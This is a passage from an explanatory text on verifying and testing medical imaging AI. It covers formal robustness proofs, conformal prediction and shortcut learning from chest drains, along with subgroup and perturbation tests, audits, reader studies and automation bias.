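Star sets avoid the error by recording how each value depends on the original inputs. The program writes a = 0.5 + 0.1α and b = 0.2 + 0.1β, with α and β between −1 and 1. Then z = 0.8 + 0.2α − 0.1β and u = 1.2 + 0.2α + 0.1β. Subtracting z from u gives y = 0.4 + 0.2β, which has the correct range.

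The step that replaces negative sums with zero is harder to compute with star sets. If a unit's sum can be either positive or negative, an exact method must handle the two cases separately, so 30 such units can produce up to 2³⁰ cases, about a billion. An approximate method covers both cases with one larger region, which is faster but makes the ranges too wide again.

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe the latest version of NNV, a verification tool that uses star sets. They compared the methods on 40 test cases from ACAS Xu, a group of small networks for preventing aircraft collisions:

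| Method | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Out of time (15 minutes) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 4 | 36 | 0 | 0.07 seconds |
| Approximate star sets | 19 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 0.8 seconds |
| Exact star sets | 17 | 6 | 0 | 17 | about 70 seconds when it finished |

The exact method proved fewer cases than the approximate one because it often ran out of time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the same trade-off between completeness and speed. The comparison comes from NNV's developers. The interval results come from a competing product whose more precise method does not accept this type of requirement.

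An undecided case may be safe or unsafe. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, part of NNV's documentation, suggests trying a smaller ε for such cases. A smaller ε may allow a proof, but the requirement proved is weaker, so a manufacturer should choose ε on medical grounds before running the tool.

### Proofs for medical images

Large images are harder to handle, partly because small changes add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of an image's pixels, where each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If each pixel can change by up to ε = 1/255, the output can shift by 0.03 on a 28 × 28 image but by more than 10 on a 512 × 512 image. Large images also take more memory, because a star set needs one direction for each pixel that can change, and each direction is itself an image. For a 512 × 512 radiograph, that makes about 69 billion numbers, or 275 gigabytes if the program stores them all at four bytes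 each.

The difficulty of a proof depends less on the number of parameters than on how many pixels can change and how many units can switch between zero and a positive value. *NNV* (2020) already reported that the tool could analyse photograph classifiers with more than 100 million parameters.

NNV3 adds VolumeStar, a star set for stacks of images such as videos and CT scans. Tumlin and colleagues mention 3D medical imaging as a use, but they tested VolumeStar on four-frame videos of handwritten digits. NNV3 proved local robustness for seven of ten videos at each ε tested (1/255, 2/255 and 3/255) and left the other three undecided, taking 36 to 38 seconds per video on average. With only ten videos, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Each video also has only a few thousand pixels, while a chest CT with 300 slices of 512 × 512 pixels has about 79 million.

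The abstract of *NNV3* lists medical imaging among the new benchmarks, but the evaluation has no results for medical images. For lung radiographs, Tumlin and colleagues refer to earlier work by some of the same researchers, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

Any proof also applies only to one exact network. Stuart (2025) reports in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation* that researchers in medical image analysis discourage using the same network on different data sets, because each network learns from few patients. A developer who retrains the network for another hospital therefore needs new proofs. Even rounding the parameters to save memory changes the network. Tumlin and colleagues allowed for rounding one layer of a digit classifier to 8 bits and could still prove that the answer stayed the same for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier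 method. NNV3 cannot yet analyse attention layers, which many newer image models use.

### Conformal prediction

The statistical guarantee for lung radiographs is based on conformal prediction, a method that uses known errors to set a limit for the next one. Suppose developers test software that measures kidney volume on 19 patients whose true volumes they know, and its errors, from smallest to largest, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 ml.

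A twentieth patient arrives. The method assumes that the 20 patients are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of being one of the two largest. With a probability of at least 90%, it is therefore no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 known errors, which is 12 ml. If the software measures 150 ml, the developers can report a range of 138 to 162 ml. In general, for m known errors and a permitted failure rate δ, the limit is the known error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (m + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.

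This calculation works for a network of any size because it does not depend on how the network produces its answers. But the guarantee is an average over all patients, so when a finding is rare, a program that never flags anything can meet the guarantee while missing every case. Developers can prevent this by calculating a separate limit from patients who have a pneumothorax.

The guarantee also fails under drift, because new patients are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that adds 4 ml to every error. An error now stays within the 12 ml limit only if it would previously have been 8 ml or less, as it was for 14 of the 19 patients. The reported range is therefore right for about 74% of patients instead of the promised 90%. The hospital can calculate a new limit, but only after finding the true volumes for a group of patients scanned on the new machine.

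In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) apply the method to altered versions of a single image instead of to different patients. One of their networks has 14.8 million parameters and outlines the lungs on 512 × 512 radiographs. The researchers either altered the whole image slightly or darkened some of its bright pixels. They used 8,000 random alterations to calculate a range for the network's output at each pixel. A pixel counts as robust if its whole range gives the same label as the original image.

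The researchers set the limit at the second-largest of the 8,000 deviations. More than 0.1% of all possible alterations can exceed this limit only if at most one of the 8,000 came from the most extreme 0.1%. The probability of that is

0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.003

The researchers can therefore be 99.7% confident that the ranges hold for at least 99.9% of the alterations. A stricter guarantee needs many more samples. In a smaller example, they used 200,000 samples for a guarantee covering at least 99.99% of the alterations.

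In experiments with 200 test images, the analysis took an average of 5.6 minutes per lung radiograph and 9.8 minutes per retinal scan. A hospital could in principle analyse each new radiograph as it arrives. This would also avoid drift, because the random alterations would come from that radiograph. In Huang and colleagues' study, the analysis would have finished after the software's flag but before most of the radiologists' notifications.

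However, the guarantee is weaker than a proof of local robustness because it covers 99.9% of random alterations, and the most harmful alteration may be among the remaining 0.1%. Hashemi and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee because exact methods cannot handle networks of this kind. Their network only outlines the lungs and does not look for disease.

### A drug dose as an exact requirement

Proofs can do more when the concepts in the requirement are already numbers. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. The network takes five numbers as input (the drug's concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.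 The requirement is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit. The concentration is one of the network's inputs and the dose is its output, so there is no grounding problem.

The researchers use a standard formula for the concentration at time t after a dose D:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates it, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ), and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. The requirement for a single dose is therefore

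c + r·D ≤ C_safe

where c is the concentration just before the dose and r is the peak rise per milligram. With invented values of kₐ = 1 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours, and a dose of 1,000 mg raises the concentration by 15.5 mg per litre. If the safe limit is 40 mg per litre and the patient is already at 20, the network may give at most about 1,290 mg. At 30 mg per litre it may give only half as much.

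A solver called Marabou checks this inequality for all permitted combinations of the five inputs, including ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. Sirman and colleagues then prove that the concentration stays below the limit however long the treatment lasts. The network gives a dose every 12 hours. By the time of each new dose, the earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their contribution can only fall. If the concentration is within the limit at one dose, the inequality ensures that it stays there until the next, when the same argument applies. The researchers checked this reasoning with Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. But the proof assumes that Marabou's result is correct, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

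The formula is a more serious weakness. It treats the body as a single container and assumes that the patient swallows the drug. For severe infections, doctors normally give vancomycin into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. The training data came from 50 simulated patients. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network's doses would treat an infection, and a network that gave almost no drug would also meet the safety requirement. But a doctor can read the formula's assumptions and object to them, which is much harder with a concept that a network has learned from labels.

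### Con-spec and visual concepts

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) tried to write requirements about visual concepts in a form that a solver can check. Their language, Con-spec, can express comparisons of how strongly two concepts appear in an image. One requirement is that if a model answers "truck", the image must show wheels more strongly than ears. Checking such requirements could reveal that a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

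The researchers measured the strength of each concept with CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts an image or a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers, and it is trained so that the vectors of matching images and sentences point in similar directions. To represent "metallic", they averaged the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between this average and the image's vector.

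The model under test was ResNet18, an image classifier that produces a vector of 512 numbers before its last layer. The researchers fitted a formula to convert this vector into CLIP's, and the formula explained 79% of the variation on test images. This let them start the proof from ResNet18's vector instead of the pixels. The solver then had to analyse only the last layer and some linear inequalities, which took at most a few seconds per requirement.

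The proof is faster this way, but it now depends on whether CLIP recognises the concept and whether the conversion preserves it. CLIP was unreliable for the concept "text" on pictures of trucks. In another case, CLIP correctly recognised a plane from the photograph but classified it as a ship when given the converted vector. Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only for the meaning that this procedure gives each concept.

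The proofs also depend on which vectors they cover. Mangal and colleagues wanted to cover all realistic images, but nobody knows how to describe that set mathematically, so they used ranges around the vectors of known images instead. The requirements held only in small regions, some of which contained a single vector. In larger regions, many violations came from vectors that probably do not correspond to any real image.

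Mangal and colleagues tested the idea only on everyday photographs. For pneumothorax, a developer might require "edge of the lung" to be stronger than "chest drain" whenever the software raises a flag. This could expose software that has learned to look for drains. However, it would also count some correct flags as violations, because a patient with a drain may still have a small pneumothorax whose edge is much fainter than the drain. The developer would also need labelled radiographs to show that the vision-language model can recognise the edge of a lung.

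### Robust wrong answers

A proof of local robustness can apply to a wrong answer as well as a right one. Suppose the triage software mistakes a skin fold for the edge of the lung and gives the radiograph a score of 0.95, above its threshold of 0.5. Robustness will often be easier to prove for this image than for a faint but real pneumothorax with a score of 0.55, because the higher score has further to fall before the answer changes. Counting only images where the model's answer matches the label will not exclude this one if the reader who labelled it also misread the skin fold.

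Proofs are most useful for requirements that someone can state completely in numbers, such as a maximum drug concentration or a score that stays above a threshold when the exposure changes slightly. No one has stated "this patient has a pneumothorax" as a condition on pixels, so none of these proofs can show that the diagnosis is right.

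## Tests on stored images

Most of the evidence about imaging models comes from simple tests on stored images. Testers take images from a hospital archive, obtain a reference answer for each one from a person or a CT scan, run the finished model unchanged, and count its errors. Because they have these answers, they do not need to define pneumothorax in terms of pixels. The tests are much cheaper than a clinical trial and put no patient at risk. But the results apply directly only to the images tested, so their value depends on how the testers chose those images.

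### Choosing the images and the threshold

All the images of one patient belong in either the development set or the test set, because a model tested on a patient it has already seen may recognise the patient's ribs or pacemaker instead of the disease. According to *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart MRI, papers that test on randomly chosen images usually report an accuracy above 95%, while those that test on new patients report 60% to 90%. These papers studied different tasks, so the way they split the images may not explain the whole difference. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* reports a test with no errors. The researchers had removed duplicate files but had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring slices of one person's brain may have ended up in both the training set and the test set.

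New patients from the same hospital still make for an easy test, because the scanners and working habits are the same. Togunwa, Babatunde and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence*, trained a network on 5,232 public radiographs of children. It classified 86% of the internal test images correctly, but only 58% of 190 radiographs from two centres in Ibadan, Nigeria. Labelling all 190 as pneumonia would have been correct for 51%. The researchers suspect that differences in equipment and image resolution caused the drop. But they had also used the internal test images as their validation set, which probably inflated the 86%, and doctors at different hospitals may not mean the same thing by "pneumonia".

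Measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose a model finds 95% of large pneumothoraces and 60% of small ones. Its sensitivity is 88% if 80% of the test cases are large and 74% if only 40% are. A manufacturer can therefore raise the score without improving the model, by adding more large pneumothoraces to the test set.

Testers have to fix the threshold before they see any results, or the figures will look better than they should, as they do on a validation set used for tuning. Even a threshold fixed in advance can work at one hospital and fail at another. If the second hospital's scanner lowers every score by 0.2, a pneumothorax that would have scored 0.6 scores 0.4 and falls below a threshold of 0.5. The AUC stays the same because the ranking of the images doesn't change.

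Finally, a test result needs a confidence interval. If the invented triage software flags 288 of 300 pneumothoraces, it scores the required 96%, but the 95% interval runs from about 93% to 98%. For the invented group of hospitals with 1,000 pneumothoraces a year, that range corresponds to 23 to 69 missed cases and from one to three or four patients harmed, when the hospitals decided to tolerate two. To show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 96%, the software may miss no more than six of the 300, which is a score of 98%.

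### The rule of three

A test without any failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p and the n test cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With 300 cases and no failures, the failure rate could still be 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

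For sensitivity, n includes only the images with the finding. At a prevalence of 1%, a hospital has to go through about 30,000 consecutive radiographs to find 300 pneumothoraces. The cases must also be independent. If the 300 images come from 100 patients and a model tends to get either all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the limit is closer to 3%. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, which safety standards require of some critical subsystems, testers would need about three billion cases without a failure, which is more than any archive holds.

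### Chest drains and the pneumothorax score

Even a large test can mislead if the positive images have something in common besides the disease. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a public network trained on the NIH chest radiographs. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published result it was meant to reproduce. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain.

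A chest drain is a tube that doctors push through the chest wall to let the air out. On a radiograph, it usually means that somebody has already found and treated the pneumothorax. The radiologist checked all the pneumothorax images in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network had an AUC of 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one, and its positive predictive values were 90% and 60%. So it did worse on untreated patients, who are in danger and whom triage software is supposed to find.

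The size of this gap is uncertain. If the researchers compared both groups with the same negative images, the overall AUC would have to be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87. Pneumothoraces without a drain may also be smaller and so harder for anyone to see. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues prefer the explanation that the network had learned to look for drains, which is very plausible. A drain is a thick, bright line, much easier to detect than the edge of a lung, and a network that uses it gets a lower loss in training.

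### Newer models on the same test

Later models have the same weakness as the 2019 network. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, networks trained on very large collections and then adapted to particular tasks. The test used 4,758 radiographs from a pneumothorax competition, half of them positive. A chest tube was present in 74% of the positive images and 11% of the negative ones. A program that only detected chest tubes, but did so perfectly, would have a sensitivity of 74%, a specificity of 89% and an AUC of 0.81 for pneumothorax. The eight models had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.96, which look much less impressive compared with 0.81 than with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

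The researchers then looked at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, so that size could not easily explain the result. When they trained only a final layer on top of each model, sensitivity was 84% to 97% on images with a tube and 44% to 58% on images without one. Retraining the whole network raised the best result without a tube to 72%, but most of the others stayed at 50% or below. The paper describes the results without a tube as no better than random guessing. That is too harsh if the values are sensitivities, because a sensitivity of 50% is no better than guessing only if the model also flags at least half the healthy patients. The estimates are also rough, since each round of testing included only about 28 small pneumothoraces without a tube.

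Tubes did not help when the models had to outline the air. The best Dice score for small pneumothoraces was 0.31 without a tube and 0.26 with one. A tube indicates that there is probably air somewhere in the chest, but not where the air's boundary is.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared six models trained on radiographs paired with written reports. Five of them detected pneumothorax better when the positive images showed drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so its performance had little room to fall. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers in MedCLIP, one of the other five, and found signs of shortcut learning at several depths.

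Much of this evidence comes from one hospital. Sourget and colleagues ran their drain test on the NIH collection, and the competition images appear to come from it too. Tests at other hospitals could use the design in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which also includes images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. Its test sets contain equal numbers of four kinds of image: pneumothorax with a drain, pneumothorax without one, a drain alone, and neither. On such a set, the program that only detects tubes has a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, the same as guessing.

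When models answer questions in words, fluent explanations can make their failures harder to notice. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five open models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about NIH radiographs. Of the 432 images with a pneumothorax, Lingshu detected 67% and MedGemma 38%. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none, so by the rule of three their true sensitivity on such images is probably below 0.7%. Both still gave fluent explanations, for example that the lungs were "well-expanded". A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters detected 4%.

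The paper's title describes MedGemma better than it describes these two models. Their average accuracy over seven findings was 52% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the average was already a clear warning. MedGemma had the best average, 70%, and still missed 62% of the pneumothoraces. When Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on competition images with outlines drawn by radiologists, the two failing models again found none of the 432 pneumothoraces. This largely rules out wrong labels as the cause, but it probably doesn't rule out something peculiar to the NIH images. All these models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

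### Cues from the hospital and the scanner

A chest drain is at least connected with pneumothorax, but models can also use cues that have nothing to do with the patient. In 2018, Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify almost without error which hospital system a chest radiograph came from. If one hospital supplies most of the sick patients in a collection, a model can predict the disease well by identifying the hospital.

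*Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes an extreme case in photographs of the retina. The researchers pooled several public collections to train models on seven categories. All the images of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes, came from a collection of images 1,024 pixels wide, and the rest came from collections of images 512 pixels wide. The rule "diabetic retinopathy if the image is 1,024 pixels wide" was right for 11,221 of 11,223 images. Developers normally resize images to a common width before giving them to a network, but resizing can leave differences in sharpness that the network may detect. The researchers found the problem themselves and rebuilt the data set. Before training anything, developers should check whether file size, image width or scanner name predicts the label, which takes a few minutes.

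Accuracy can also differ between sites within a single test that covers several countries. Mwaniki, Kamanu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Machine Learning Methods Incorporating Individual Reader Annotations*, trained networks to sort 4,172 radiographs of children with severe pneumonia into five categories defined by the World Health Organization. The best network classified 61% of the test images correctly overall, but the figure was 71% in Bangladesh, 70% in Kenya, 53% in South Africa and 45% in Zambia. Every country had also supplied training images, so this was not an external test, and accuracy might be lower still in a new country.

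Part of the variation in accuracy between countries comes from the mix of cases. The network recognised 80% of the normal radiographs, which implies that it recognised about 48% of the others. Only 31% of the Zambian images were normal, compared with about half in most other countries. If nothing else had differed, the network's accuracy in Zambia would have been about 58%, but it was 13 points lower. One possible explanation is that Zambia used scanned films instead of digital images, although one of the two Bangladeshi sites did too. The labels were also imprecise, since the first two readers agreed on only 44% of the images.

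The models in this study and in Togunwa and colleagues' study are older designs, and newer ones may transfer better. But newer models will often start with the same disadvantage, because developers train and validate most systems on adults in high-income countries, according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026).

### Subgroup tests

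The remedy for misleading averages is to report results separately for groups of patients or images. In the 2019 study, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find these groups.

One way to test a model on particular kinds of case is to list the kinds in advance and label the test images accordingly. For a network that detects hip fractures, this showed a sensitivity of 98% overall but 90% for subtle fractures and 91% for fractures of the neck of the thigh bone. The subtle fractures barely affect the overall figure because they were only 38 of the 643 fractures. Their small number also makes the 90% imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 76% to 96%.

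Another way is to look through the errors for a pattern, which is how the radiologist discovered the drains. This doesn't need a list, but it depends on what the person happens to notice, and a rare group may contribute only one or two errors.

A program can also cluster images that the network represents similarly and compare the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint radiographs, the clusters did not separate the groups that mattered, even though the network did much worse on worn joints (AUC 0.76) than overall (0.91).

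Tests usually group patients by age and sex because hospitals record them, and these groups can reveal large differences. In a test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the share of retinopathy cases that a model missed differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 points between the sexes. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures do not always occur in groups that the recorded information identifies. The NIH collection, for example, records age and sex but not drains. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises collecting the information needed to identify each subgroup when the images are collected.

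Testing many subgroups raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. If a model performs equally well in 20 independent subgroups and a tester applies a 5% significance test to each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The tester can name the few most important subgroups in advance and treat a difference found in any other subgroup as a reason for a new test.

### Changing the image on purpose

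A subgroup test compares different patients, who may differ in ways the tester doesn't know about. To avoid this problem, a perturbation test changes a single image and compares the model's answers before and after. Some changes, such as a slight rotation, should not affect the answer. Salay and Czarnecki proposed invariants of this kind for pedestrian detectors. Other changes should affect the answer, and testing them detects a model that never flags anything.

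In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They kept each question the same and replaced the radiograph with another patient's. A correct answer should change if only one of the two patients has the finding, and stay the same otherwise.

Four models clearly used the image. They kept 74% to 82% of their correct answers when the correct answer stayed the same, but changed only 48% to 60% of them when it was reversed. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Two of the eight models were language models that never received the image. One of these scored 55% overall, higher than two of the models that did receive it. It scored 92% on a group of questions in which the finding was always present, because it says "yes" to most questions about findings. A high score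 on such a group therefore does not show that a model used the image.

The researchers also blacked out either the area that a radiologist had marked or an area of the same size elsewhere. If an answer depends on the finding, only blacking out the marked area should affect it. The models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked area than in correct answers that did not, so a hospital could not use their confidence to identify the answers based on visible evidence. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the models scored between 50% and 73%.

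Synthetic edits are meant to change one feature of an image realistically, whereas swapping patients changes the whole image and a black square looks unlike anything seen in ordinary practice. RadEdit, which Microsoft researchers described in 2023, uses an image generator to redraw one area of a radiograph while keeping another unchanged. A tester can remove the pneumothorax and leave the drain in place. If the model's pneumothorax score stays high, the model was probably relying on the drain.

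The weakness of this method is the generator, which may leave traces that the model reacts to or fail to remove all the air. Samala and colleagues warn about such artefacts in synthetic images generally and want developers to confirm results on real patients. Radiologists should therefore examine the edited images before anyone draws conclusions from them. Even then, the edits can reveal only the shortcuts that someone thought to test.

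### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues combined these methods in the medical algorithmic audit, a procedure they published in 2022. The auditors describe the model's intended use and how an error could harm a patient. They then examine the model's errors, test subgroups and try to provoke failures with difficult or altered images. Finally, they decide how to address each risk, for example by retraining the model, excluding certain patients or warning users. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share responsibility for auditing. This makes sense, because an audit needs both the developers' knowledge of the model and the hospital's knowledge of its patients.

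In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a model that detects hip fractures. The researchers had trained it on images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 200 images with a fracture and 200 without, also from Adelaide, it had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. On images from Stanford in California, its AUC was still 0.980. Many researchers would have called the model ready for clinical use based on these results.

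The audit found two problems. First, the model still ranked the Stanford images well, but the threshold chosen in Adelaide gave a substantially different balance between missed fractures and false alarms. A hospital that installed the model with its original threshold would not have got the performance that the AUC suggested. Second, the model made more errors on abnormal bones, for example in patients with Paget's disease, which thickens and deforms bone. Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model* describes these problems as barriers to safe use.

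Both problems have practical solutions. A hospital can set the threshold on its own images before switching the software on, and the manufacturer can exclude patients with known bone disease. Nobody could have chosen them from the AUC alone. But an audit has no clear stopping point, and if the auditors find nothing, they may just have looked in the wrong place.

### When a model drafts the whole report

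All these tests require a fixed list of findings. A model that writes a full report can mention or omit any finding, including one that nobody thought to test. Testers cannot measure sensitivity and specificity for an open list, so they compare the model's draft with a reference report or the image and count the errors.

Counting matching words does not work as a way to score draft reports, because "no pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax" differ by one word, while two correct reports may share hardly any sentences. Yu and colleagues (2023) had radiologists sort the errors in draft reports into six categories: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier image that is not in the reference report, and a missing comparison. The radiologists also judged whether each error was clinically significant. A missed pneumothorax normally is, while a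 missed old rib fracture often is not. This judgment is the weak point of the method, because it depends on the patient and the radiologist. For instance, the location of a tube's tip matters a great deal in a patient who has just received the tube.

In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, Tanno and colleagues (2025) had a panel of board-certified radiologists compare reports by a model called Flamingo-CXR with the original human reports. For images of patients outside intensive care, the panel found clinically significant errors in both reports in 24.8% of cases, in only the model's report in 22.8%, and in only the human report in 14.0%. So about 48% of the model's reports and about 39% of the human reports contained such errors.

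The human figure is surprisingly high, so a test that treats the original report as correct will count many of the radiologist's mistakes against the model. The figure may be high partly because the readers were strict, since radiologists often disagree about what is significant. Flamingo-CXR is no longer recent, and current models may do better, but they need the same kind of test.

In a simpler test, Lotfinia and colleagues showed models a radiograph with a report sentence and asked whether the sentence described the image. Of the 696 sentences, 576 contained a deliberately inserted error. Inserting errors makes the correct answer certain, but these errors may not resemble the ones that models make when they write. The set is also unbalanced, so a program that rejected every sentence would score 83%.

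Small error rates add up in a long report. If each report implicitly answers 100 questions and the model has an independent 0.1% chance of getting each one wrong, almost 10% of its reports will contain an error. A manufacturer could therefore set one limit for the share of reports with any clinically significant error and separate limits for the most dangerous findings. Pneumothorax, for example, would have its own minimum sensitivity, and the test would need several hundred confirmed cases, as for a triage model.

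### Doctors and patients outside the archive

Suppose an archive contains 100 confirmed pneumothoraces. The radiologists who originally read the images reported 92 of them, and the software flags 90. The software could still be useful if it flags most of the eight that the radiologists missed, and testers can check this by comparing its flags with the old reports. But they cannot tell whether a radiologist who saw a flag on one of those eight images would have changed the report or dismissed the flag as another false alarm. They also cannot tell whether the patient would have had a drain sooner, or would have recovered just as well without one.

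## Reader studies and clinical trials

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* combines one emergency physician's answers on stored radiographs with the software's, but says that the results do not represent observed AI-assisted performance. The table lists four kinds of study that test a model in use, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Design | Who sees the output | What it can show that stored images cannot |
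|---|---|---|
| Reader study | Doctors in an experiment that affects no patient | Whether the software improves doctors' answers |
| Silent deployment | Nobody who treats the patients | Whether the software works on today's images and computer systems |
| Prospective cohort | Doctors who treat patients, when they or their hospital choose to use it | What happens to patients in routine use |
| Randomised trial | Doctors who treat patients, for a group of patients picked by chance | Whether the software caused the difference |

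### Reader studies of pneumothorax

In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 18 readers at a Taiwanese hospital rated 125 radiographs for pneumothorax on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". A month later they rated the same radiographs again with the AI software's heat map beside each image.

| Readers (three per group) | AUC without software | AUC with software |
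|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Senior radiology residents | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Senior radiographers, who take the images | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Junior radiology residents | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Recently graduated doctors | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Junior radiographers | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The least experienced readers gained the most from the software. On one radiograph with a deep sulcus sign, only the radiologists were sure of the pneumothorax without the software, but every group was sure with it. The software alone had an AUC of 0.97, which no group reached even when using it. Part of that gap may come from the rating scale, since readers chose from five answers while the software gave a percentage. The rest suggests that readers sometimes overruled the software when it was right.

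The software session always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Having half the readers start with the software would have avoided this. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care doctors instead recorded an answer for each radiograph, saw the heat map immediately afterwards and answered again. This shows which answers the software changed, but a doctor who has just committed to an answer may treat the software differently from one who sees the radiograph and heat map together.

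A better diagnosis helps the patient only if the doctor acts on it. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments whether they would order a CT scan. Doctors initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times when the pneumothorax was subtle. After seeing the software's correct annotation, they said they would order a CT in 211 of these cases but not in the other 128.

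Across all images, the share of answers in favour of a CT rose from 8% to 27%, but this comparison is unreliable. In the first question, doctors could choose a CT only if they were unsure, so anyone who correctly answered "yes" counted as not wanting one. The researchers also used only images that the software had classified correctly, so the study cannot show how doctors respond to the software's mistakes.

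### Automation bias

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* by giving radiologists made-up AI results. The radiologists read 90 chest radiographs, half from patients with lung cancer, and decided who needed a follow-up CT. They did this once without AI and three times with results they believed came from real AI programs. The researchers had made the results wrong for 12 radiographs, labelling four with cancer as normal and eight without cancer as abnormal.

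| | Without AI | AI result kept in the patient's file | AI result deleted afterwards | Result kept, with a box around suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses among the four cancers called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unnecessary CTs among the eight images called abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The radiologists made far more mistakes on these images with the AI than without it. They were more likely to accept a false alarm when the result would stay on file, perhaps because a record of disagreeing with the software could be used against them later. The box seemed to reduce misses, but the session with the box always came last.

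The size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers analysed only five radiologists, because a sixth suspected the deception. Each of the five read four cancers, so each column has 20 readings. The 95% interval for the 33% is 21% to 47%. An older experiment that Bernstein and colleagues cite found an effect in the same direction. When detection software missed a cancer on a mammogram, 21% of the readers using it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it.

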